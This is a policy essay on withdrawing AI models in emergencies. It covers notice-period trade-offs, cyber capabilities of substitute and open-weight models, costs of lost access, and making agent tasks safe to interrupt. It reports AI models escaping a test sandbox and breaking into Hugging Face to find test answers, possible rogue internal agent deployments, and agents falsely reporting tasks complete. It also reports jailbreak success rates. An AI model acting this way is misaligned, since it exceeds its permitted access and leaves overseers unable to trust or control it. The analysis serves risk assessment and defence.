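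Open-weight models offer some evidence about h, because nobody can withdraw them and any harm has time to appear. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that by some accounts had comparable hacking skills. Some weeks later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that a leak of Mythos would have looked more like an acceleration of existing cyberattacks than a new kind of risk.

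A rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier judgement but is "nervous about it". Companies were repairing many of the flaws, and an attacker who finds one still has to complete several more steps before anyone is hurt. The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of harm, because defenders looking for flaws to fix raise it too. After two months of unrestricted access to such a model, people who follow the subject closely still disagreed about how much damage it was doing.

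The formula also assumes a steady rate of harm. An announcement could raise that rate, because attackers would hurry to use the model while they can. If the announcement doubled the hourly harm in the example, the best notice period would fall from 34 hours to about 18. The benefits of notice may not grow steadily either. A bank that needs 80 minutes to prepare gets little from 40 minutes' notice, and a clinic with no technical staff at weekends may get nothing from a warning on Friday night.

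The formula also treats a dollar of disruption and a dollar of catastrophe alike, although a shutdown is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. This is a reason for shorter notice than the formula gives, especially if investigators expect to know more by the next morning. If h has no limit, the best notice is zero on any suspicion, so officials again need a further test, such as imminent danger.

### What other models could do in June

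Researchers have come closest to measuring s, the share of the harm that withdrawal removes, because they can test whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic did this for the jailbreak behind the June order and found that weaker models could do the same work, including two from other companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic also said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

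If these tests are right, s was close to zero for what the Amazon researchers had found, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to any of several other models that same evening. As s approaches zero, the formula gives ever longer notice periods, which in effect means the developer has no reason to withdraw the model.

Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was trying to get its model back into service, and its announcement does not explain how much guidance the other models received. Guidance could matter a lot, because a flaw is much easier to find when someone points to the right piece of code.

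Officials may also have been worried about a universal jailbreak, which, unlike the narrow one reported, would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities. Anthropic describes the model underneath Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other, so by the company's own account, withdrawal would have removed a large share of the harm from a universal jailbreak. The company argued that such a jailbreak was unlikely, since testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one without success. A test of what one narrow jailbreak produced cannot show how likely a universal one was.

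### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit what any withdrawal can achieve because they remain available when closed models are withdrawn. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order against Fable 5. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still off, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had closed the gap.

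Early tests by Graphistry and Semgrep supported this view. The companies found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap, judging GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

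The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached much the same result on short tasks that test individual hacking skills. On a longer test, in which a model has to attack a simulated company network from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

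These tests may disagree because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, shows the difference. The table draws on UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). "Full control" means that the attacker can run any program on the target machine.

| Test | Most capable closed models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
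| Known browser flaws exploited to gain full control | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 28.5 | Step 17 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 6 and 7 for the two best | 1 |

If harm were proportional to success in these tests, withdrawing the closed models would prevent about 85% of the harm from network attacks, because an attacker limited to Kimi K3 would complete one attack in ten instead of six or seven. It would also prevent all of the harm from exploits that give full control, but almost none of the harm from finding simple flaws. The value of s therefore depends on which of these abilities people fear.

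Even these figures are probably too high for the withdrawal of a single model, because the other closed models would remain. An attacker would also first have to defeat the closed models' safeguards, which the testers switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

The gap also closes with time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks on its own to that of Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments consider open-weight models more dangerous than its own.

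Independent tests leave little doubt that GLM-5.3 is capable, though they suggest that it remains further behind. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. One attack took about $1,000 of computing. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users.

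The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 complex attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but still behind the leading models. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that would match it with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

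A withdrawal therefore only delays harm, perhaps by half a year for a frontier model and by less for one that others have nearly matched. The delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

In the first hours, s may be higher than any comparison of models suggests, because attackers can depend on the withdrawn model too. A criminal group that has built its agents around one model has to find and test a replacement and perhaps get past a new set of safeguards, and an attack in progress may fail in the meantime. But a group that has prepared a fallback could switch in minutes, just as a well-prepared bank could.

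In December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. The network had stronger defences than earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and testers had found no substitute for the two Astra models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says AISI expects to test other companies' models later, so a rival may already have the same ability. If none does, s would be high for this kind of attack, provided OpenAI withdrew both models. Withdrawing only the newer one would leave attackers with another that can do the same thing.

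### Copies made before the withdrawal

Withdrawing a model does not remove stolen copies of its weights. A rival can also copy part of the model's ability without the weights by training another model on large numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved it, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

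How much a distilled copy reduces s depends on how good the copy is. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that copies made without permission do not match the full performance of the original, although they may appear to on selected tests. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true. Lebovic's example is the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

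Withdrawal at least stops anyone from collecting more answers. This is a reason to act early and another reason not to give notice to anonymous accounts, since a distiller could spend the notice period collecting as many answers as possible. Fable 5 had been public for only three days in June, so rivals had little time to copy it.

### Moving to a less guarded model

Most people who lose access to a model are honest and switch to another one. If the replacement has weaker safeguards, the withdrawal may make some kinds of misuse easier.

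The June withdrawal probably left customers with a model that was easier to misuse. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, which seems to have been its best-guarded public model, and left Opus 4.8 available. When 0DIN tried the jailbreaks it had already collected on successive Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and only 11 on Fable 5. The order cut the testing of Fable 5 short, and 0DIN expected to find more.

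Opus 4.8 is also less capable, so a successful jailbreak of it gives an attacker less help. The move would still have reduced the danger from tasks that need Fable 5's full ability, but it may have slightly increased the danger from tasks that both models can do, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, which would make s negative for those tasks.

Some customers would have gone to other companies, whose safeguards vary even more, as FAR.AI's tests showed. Before withdrawing a model, a developer or government should ask which models its users will turn to and how easy those are to misuse. Ideally, the developer's own fallback would be both weaker and well guarded.

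### When defenders lose the model too

Withdrawing a model with strong hacking skills also takes it away from the people who use it to find and fix software flaws. Members of Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once the software's owner has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

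The calculation can include this benefit. Let g be the additional harm that defenders prevent per hour by using the model instead of their next best tool. An extra hour of notice then costs p·s·h − g instead of p·s·h. If g is $500,000 in the original example, the best notice rises from 34 hours to about 51. If g is greater than p·s·h, withdrawing the model does more harm than good, however much notice customers get. g isn't multiplied by p because defenders lose the model whether or not the alarm is true. A false alarm therefore does harm even if every customer has a perfect fallback.

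Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, made a version of this argument to SC Media in June. He said defenders must assume attackers already have leading models, or older ones almost as powerful, and that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". In the calculation, his view corresponds to a low s, because attackers have good substitutes, and a high g, because law-abiding defenders have to do without the model. Camille Stewart Gloster similarly warned Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of flaws.

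Capdevielle's argument is weaker than it sounds because attackers and defenders can both use substitutes. If an older model is nearly as useful to attackers, it should be nearly as useful to defenders, so g is low as well. Defenders would be worse off only if something kept them from using the substitute, such as a company rule against Chinese models, or if the best model helped them much more than it helped attackers. Nobody seems to have measured g for the 19 days in June. The most useful figure would be the number of serious flaws that Glasswing members repaired late because they had lost Mythos 5.

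A staged withdrawal avoids much of the problem. A developer that can identify trusted defenders can let them keep access and cut off everyone else, which reduces the danger from attackers while losing little of g.

### Danger inside the developer

Even if no substitute exists, withdrawing a product does not affect what the model does inside the company that made it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

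Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from every customer would not have affected the copies running in the test, and the prototype had no customers, so s was zero for this incident.

Other measures helped. Hugging Face detected the intruders and stopped them on its own systems, and OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity from their side. Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. It also tightened controls on its research computers, although this slowed its work.

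Before OpenAI's staff got in touch, Hugging Face had begun to contain the attack and to use its own open-source models to reconstruct what had happened. No developer or government could have taken those models away during the emergency. Openness reduces s for attackers, but it can also give defenders a dependable fallback.

Internal use carries risks beyond a single badly isolated test. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people knowing.

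## What sudden loss of a model costs

A developer deciding how much notice to give also needs to know D, the harm from the disruption if customers get no notice. Researchers have measured parts of this harm in a few cases where many people lost a model or a chatbot on the same day.

### Developers who lost Fable 5

The June withdrawal is useful to researchers because every customer lost Fable 5 at once, for reasons unrelated to their work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to study the withdrawal's effect. Programmers propose a change by opening a pull request, and someone with permission then merges it into the project. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model it used, so Hua could see which pull requests Fable 5 had helped write.

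Hua followed 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during the three days it was available. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's results changed over the same dates. If all developers merged less work in late June, for example, the drop would cancel out. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if Fable 5 had stayed available. Beforehand, the Fable 5 users had merged 92.7% of their pull requests within seven days, and a sample of the control group had merged a similar share, 91.5%.

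During the withdrawal, the share of the first group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 69% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving real software problems, compared with 80% for Fable 5. But access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Losing the model would therefore have kept one or two of every 100 pull requests from merging within a week, and probably no more than about four, though the true effect could be zero.

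The developers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 after its return, though Hua had no reliable control group for these counts. When Fable 5 came back, they named it in only 26.9% of their pull requests. This may not mean they had lost interest, because Anthropic limited subscribers' use of it for the first week and had just released another model, Sonnet 5.

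The loss was statistically significant in one of Hua's many alternative analyses, which included all pull requests and gave each developer equal weight. In that analysis, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3.6 points (interval 0.1 to 7.1). The main estimate gives more weight to people who open many pull requests, so a typical developer may have lost somewhat more than it suggests. But Hua also found that merge rates did not rise in five ordinary upgrades, when 1,208 developers moved to models that scored 5 to 18 points higher on the same test. Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving these tools work that the older model could already do.

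### What the Fable 5 study leaves out

Few people can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The developers in the study also had a close substitute, Opus 4.8, from the same company and in the same programming tool. Most seem to have switched to it and kept working.

The merge rate is also a weak measure of the work's quality. Hua checked who had merged 2,019 of the pull requests and found that authors had merged 95% of them themselves, and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows mainly that the author considered the work finished. Because these developers were already merging about 93% of their work before Fable 5 came out, the new model could have raised that share by only about seven points.

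Hua could see only some public code. During the withdrawal, about 7% of the group's pull requests carried a line crediting Claude. The study does not cover companies' private code or products that call a model each time a customer uses them.

Hua also left out the weekend right after the withdrawal, because pull requests opened then might contain code written with Fable 5. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it excludes the days when a sudden withdrawal would probably do the most damage, as requests fail and people look for a replacement. The 1.4 points are therefore an estimate of the loss from using a slightly weaker model for about two weeks after the switch was over.

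### When Italy lost ChatGPT

Italian users lost more in 2023. On March 31, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy until April 28. Investors and users had no warning. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and programmers mostly used it by copying text into and out of a chat window, so the results come from a time of much lighter use. Some people also got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and GitHub Copilot still worked.

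Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They found no overall effect on output, but the ban lowered the share of Italian users who closed an issue (a report of a bug or other problem) on a given day by nearly half a percentage point. The average share of users who did so was about 1.4%. Less experienced users produced slightly more without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been spending time on its mistakes.

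The first version of this research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a much more dramatic result. It found that developers who belonged to an organisation were 50% less likely to publish a new release of their software in the first two working days of the ban. The 2024 paper replaces that version.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. It compares Italian developers with similar ones in France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in all. Output, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and pull requests, fell by 6.4% during the ban, and less experienced developers lost the most. ChatGPT helped more experienced developers mainly by letting them learn new programming languages faster and take a larger part in reviewing and discussing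 other people's code.

The two teams therefore disagree about whether losing ChatGPT hurt beginners or helped them. The difference in study length does not fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues found the largest drop in overall output, about 8%, in the first week of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a person had produced anything on a given day, which could hide a drop from ten changes to two, but they got similar results when they counted the changes. The teams also used different comparison countries and definitions of experience. Both teams' estimates of the average effect were small, between zero and 6%.

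Share prices suggest a much larger loss. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, did 8.7% worse during the ban than expected from the comparison. Shares of young and small companies also did worse than those of older and larger ones. The Italian market as a whole did not react noticeably.

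Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly have cost these companies 8.7% of their value. For a company worth 20 times its annual profit, that fall equals about 21 months' profit. If the ban did cause the fall, investors must have feared something longer lasting. Share prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors were still worried about regulation. A government that withdraws a model may therefore also reduce the value of companies that can easily do without it for a month, because investors expect the government to do it again.

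The researchers found more direct evidence of disruption among financial analysts. Analysts in Italy, who lost ChatGPT, and analysts abroad, who kept it, cover many of the same Italian companies. The published paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. Forecasts also became less accurate. The comparison helps because bad news about a company would affect both groups.

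### Outages

Customers also lose access to models for a few hours at a time during outages. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) collects records of outages from January 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic had 303 that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day, with an average of about three hours. OpenAI had 175, with an average of about five hours. An outage differs from a withdrawal because customers expect the model back soon and may wait, but it shows which work stops first.

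Wu studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the trades and the programs that make them. Some of these programs profit from small price differences between exchanges. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level, with an interval from 49% to 92%. The number was about as low two days later, perhaps because the outage had also delayed programs at an earlier stage of development. Three days after the outage, it seems to have risen above normal as traders caught up. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal.

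Programs already in use kept trading. During outages at any of the 17 AI developers Wu covered, the number of trades exploiting price differences was 99% of normal. These programs do not call an AI model when they trade, because they have to act within milliseconds and a request to a model takes seconds. However, forced sales of borrowers' collateral were much less common during outages, and Wu could not establish why.

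Code that a model helped to write can keep working long after the model is withdrawn, but software that sends the model a request for each task stops immediately. A company could spend heavily on an AI coding assistant and lose it with little immediate harm, while a bank that uses a cheap model to check each doubtful payment might be in trouble within hours. A developer therefore can't tell from spending alone which customers most need extra time.

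Chatbot outages also seem to affect investors. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied the stock market during ChatGPT outages. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), individual trades moved prices less during outages and share prices varied less, which suggests that fewer people were trading on good information. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades normally tended to follow the view of a company that an AI model would give, but stopped doing so when ChatGPT was down.

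People may also keep some of what they learned from a model after losing access to it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found, in a study of 5,172 customer support workers, that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Wu notes that workers who had used the assistant for several months stayed faster when it went down. The assistant suggested replies that workers could read and learn from, whereas someone who hands a whole task to an agent probably learns less.

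### Four days without any chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined on a small scale what happens when people who rely heavily on AI lose every model at once, which none of these cases shows. The researchers asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go four working days without any chatbot or similar tool and to write in a diary whenever they wanted to use one.

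The participants kept working, but less comfortably. They postponed some tasks until the study ended and dropped others. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor, and an English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer. But some participants got better help from colleagues than they had from chatbots, and several felt they understood their work better.

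Ten volunteers can't show how common these problems are. The study probably also understates the worst of them, because people could choose not to join when losing AI would hurt them, and they would have no such choice in a withdrawal. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

### People who wanted GPT-4o back

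When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. So many people complained that OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

Some of the complaints were about work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the protest, describes people who had built their working methods around GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less dependable. Paying customers also resented losing the right to choose their tools. But 402 of the posts, or 27%, expressed a personal attachment to the model, for example as a companion. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who thought of the model as a friend and "cried all morning" after losing it.

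These studies cover only people who posted about the loss, so they cannot show how many users felt this way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyses a much larger set of roughly 57,000 posts, but those posts also come from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and most presumably moved to GPT-5 without protest.

Notice seems to have helped little with this kind of loss. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025 and fifteen days in 2026, and people protested both times. The campaigners did discuss notice periods and whether the replacements were ready, but fifteen days' notice gives someone who wants to keep talking to a particular model only fifteen more days with it. A replacement that behaved more like the old model would probably help these users more.

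Attachment can also make a dangerous model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model good at responding to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal. OpenAI could give in to its users in August 2025 because it had replaced GPT-4o for commercial reasons. A developer that withdrew a model for safety reasons might face the same pressure and would have to resist it.

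### What makes a withdrawal expensive

The harm from losing a model depends partly on how long people have used it. Fable 5 was available for three days, while GPT-4o was available for more than a year. Over time, customers write instructions that suit a model's habits, connect it to other software and forget how they managed without it. Longer use doesn't always make the loss worse, because people can also learn from a model, as the support workers did from their assistant. But on the whole, a developer that discovers a danger soon after launch can probably withdraw the model with little harm, and the harm will grow with each month it waits.

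A close substitute reduces the disruption, but test scores are a poor way to identify one. Opus 4.8 scored well below Fable 5, yet the switch barely affected programmers. GPT-5 was supposed to be better than GPT-4o, but some people found it no replacement at all. Customers can only find out whether a substitute works by trying it on their own tasks, ideally before an emergency. They should also try one from another developer, since a government might order a company to withdraw several models at once, as happened to Anthropic in June.

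The harm from suddenly losing a model also depends on whether the work can wait. A trader can release a new program on Thursday instead of Monday and lose little, but a bank can't leave payments unchecked until Thursday. The customers who complained in June spoke mainly of lost time, which suggests that most of their work could wait. If every customer's work could wait, immediately withdrawing even a popular model would do little harm.

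These studies mostly measure what people lose by being without a model, which is not quite the D that a developer needs. A company that is 2% less productive with the substitute will lose that 2% whether it gets an hour's notice or sixty days'. Notice only postpones that loss, but it can reduce the extra disruption of switching in a hurry, such as failed requests, missed deadlines and agents that stop halfway through a task. None of the studies compares a sudden withdrawal with a gradual one, so the evidence that losing a model often does little harm does not show how much harm a staged shutdown would prevent.

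Researchers could use the weekend that Hua left out to compare how quickly companies with and without a tested fallback restored their services after Fable 5 disappeared. The difference would be a direct estimate of how much time a tested fallback saves. It would probably be small because the model was only three days old, so a better test would be the sudden loss of a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year. No study has yet examined such a loss.

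## What happens to agents that are in the middle of a task

If a chat model is withdrawn halfway through an answer, the user can ask another model the same question. An agent may already have changed something outside the conversation, such as a bank balance, and may have been about to make a matching change. Often nobody is watching when the model is withdrawn. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic positioned Fable 5 for long runs in which the model plans in stages, delegates work to other agents and checks its own results.

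### A payment without a record

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. For each invoice, the agent locks the supplier's account in the company's books so that nobody else can pay it at the same time. It then tells the bank to send the money, records the payment and removes the lock. The model decides on each step, and the software around it, called a harness, carries out the step and passes back the result. Suppose the developer withdraws the model just after the bank accepts a payment of $18,000 for invoice 4471. When the harness sends the bank's confirmation to the model, it gets an error.

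If the harness restarts the task from the beginning, the invoice will still look unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. If the harness abandons the task, the books will show $18,000 that the company no longer has, until someone compares them with the bank statement. The lock may also stay in place, so staff can't pay the supplier's other invoices. Or the harness might switch to another model without notifying anyone. That model could record the payment correctly if it received the bank's confirmation, but it might pay a second time if it received only the original instruction.

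Agents often do harm when they try to recover from a failure halfway through a task. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose own code had crashed after making some of its changes, mostly in a simulated shopping app. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something, such as an order, and the others deleted data or did something new and wrong. Most of the agents used old or small models, so the rate for current ones may be lower. The agents in the study also still had a model to attempt the recovery, which agents may not have after a withdrawal.

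### Making a task safe to interrupt

A harness can save checkpoints, which are records of progress that let it resume a task. If the invoice agent's last checkpoint comes from before the payment, resuming may send the payment again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how LangGraph, a framework for building agents, returns to the boundary between two steps and reruns every later model request and tool action. *ACRFence* (2026) reports a survey of 12 major agent frameworks, none of which ensured that an action would happen exactly once. The invoice agent's harness should therefore save one note just before the payment and another just after it. If only the first note exists, the harness has to check with the bank whether the payment went through before it does anything else.

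An agent that checks with the bank before resending a payment can still pay twice, because the first request may still be on its way. The bank shows no payment, the agent sends another, and then the first one arrives. Li (2026) tested agents on simulated billing, email and other services where some requests failed, in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. When a service had acted and only its reply was lost, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56%. Li proves that checking can't rule out duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request can take. When delays varied widely, even waiting an hour before checking left duplicates in 16% of cases.

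A better remedy is to make the action safe to repeat. The harness attaches a unique code, called an idempotency key, to the payment. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first and sends no more money. When Li made keys available for every action, duplicates fell from 28% of cases to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

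A replacement model might well change the key, since it did not choose the original, so the harness should set it. The harness could base the key on the invoice number. The supplier's name and the amount would be a poor basis, because the company may owe the same supplier $18,000 every month. Trofimov and Novikov found that keys based on a request's content would have caught most repeated actions, but would also have matched repeats that the task required.

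Keys prevent a second payment, but they don't replace the missing record of whether the first one went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately crashed an agent's software at different points. A version that used keys without checking afterwards made no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A version that also checked the outside system recovered in all 300 tests. It ran at about a seventh of the speed of a version without protections, which would hardly matter for an agent that pays a few hundred invoices a day.

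If the company has paid twice, it can take a compensating action, in this case asking the supplier for a refund. The refund may take weeks, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot really be undone. Compensation also depends on knowing what happened. An agent that wrongly concluded it had paid twice would ask the supplier to return money the company owed.

If the harness can't settle a case, it can send the case to a staff queue with the invoice, the bank's reply and the last completed step. It shouldn't rely on the agent's account of the task, because Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

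With these measures in place, the company can bring the agent to a safe stop, which means ending the task with no action half-finished. The harness would start no new payments, check invoice 4471 with the bank, record the result, remove the lock and leave the remaining invoices to staff. Ordinary software can do all of this. A safe stop that relied on the model would fail in a sudden withdrawal.

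### Cutting off the model or its permissions

The agent's bank login keeps working after the developer withdraws the model. A harness that automatically retries failed payments can still use it, and so can a replacement model that nobody has approved for the job. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test of agent safety, treats permission limits and retry rules as part of the harness, so they normally stay the same when the model changes. The company or its bank has to revoke the login because the model's developer usually can't.

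The company can also revoke the login and leave the model running. The agent could then still read invoices and draft records for a person to approve, but it could not pay anyone. This is a useful first step if the company suspects a fault before the developer has acted. But if the company revokes every permission at once, the agent can't record the payment or remove the lock. It is better to revoke access to the bank first, and to the books once they are correct.

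Time limits on logins automate part of this work. If each login lasts ten minutes and covers a single invoice, an agent that loses its model leaves little access for anyone else to use. The harness must check that the login is still valid just before each action. In Xu's tests, software with such a check blocked all 100 actions that lacked valid permission, while software without it let all 100 through. An expired login does not reverse a payment that the bank has already accepted, and a very short limit could interrupt a task.

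### Switching to another model automatically

Many companies have not prepared their software for losing a model, even with notice. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the old model's shutdown date, although some of those projects had not visibly broken. Replacing the model took a median of 6 added lines of code in simple applications and 63 in agents. Some software hid the failure. One tool for identifying dog breeds kept answering "Golden Retriever" after its model had been shut down. An invoice agent with similar code might take the error to mean that no payment existed.

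Automatic fallback avoids the wait by sending requests to a second model as soon as the first one fails. But the second model needs to know what the first one did. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey, 2026) compared two ways of switching during a conversation. Simple switching kept the service running but lost nearly all of the conversation history, while a system that forwarded the history preserved it in 99% of 750 switches. Pandey also warns that many programs may retry at the same moment and overload the backup. Each program should wait longer after every failed attempt and add a random delay so that they don't all retry together.

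When a weaker model takes over a task, it usually does worse than the stronger model would have, but better than if it had done the whole task alone. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through real programming tasks, and the second model always kept the files that the first had edited. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

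| Models | Stronger model throughout | Switch, with the first model's full history | Switch, with files only | Weaker model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 | 63.6 |

A fallback can also fail because the harness doesn't suit it. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested five models in several harnesses in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). On one set of 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 57% in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra completed 49%. In the PI harness, Claude completed 30% and GPT-6 Astra 60%. A company switching from Claude to GPT-6 Astra would lose some performance if it used OpenHands but gain a lot if it used PI. The results differ partly because harnesses handle mistakes differently. OpenHands, for example, stopped 48 runs by a third model, Kimi K3, because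 the model kept sending an incomplete editing command.

Instructions tuned for one model sometimes work well on others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts written for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of only 1.4%, though on a reasoning test without tools. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness tuned on one model improved the results of all six other models tested. But an average can hide the failures that matter to a particular company. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models and found that an upgrade could raise the overall score and still make the answers to up to 8.3% of the questions reliably worse. The company's tests of its fallback should therefore include rare kinds of invoice, such as refunds and invoices in foreign currencies.

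The evidence on safety is also mixed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that the rates at which three models kept to an agent's rules under pressure differed by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The choice of harness can matter far more. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of harmful requests on its own but 72% inside one scientific harness, while another harness hardly changed its behaviour. A fallback model that seems safe as a chatbot may therefore behave differently with the agent's tools and instructions.

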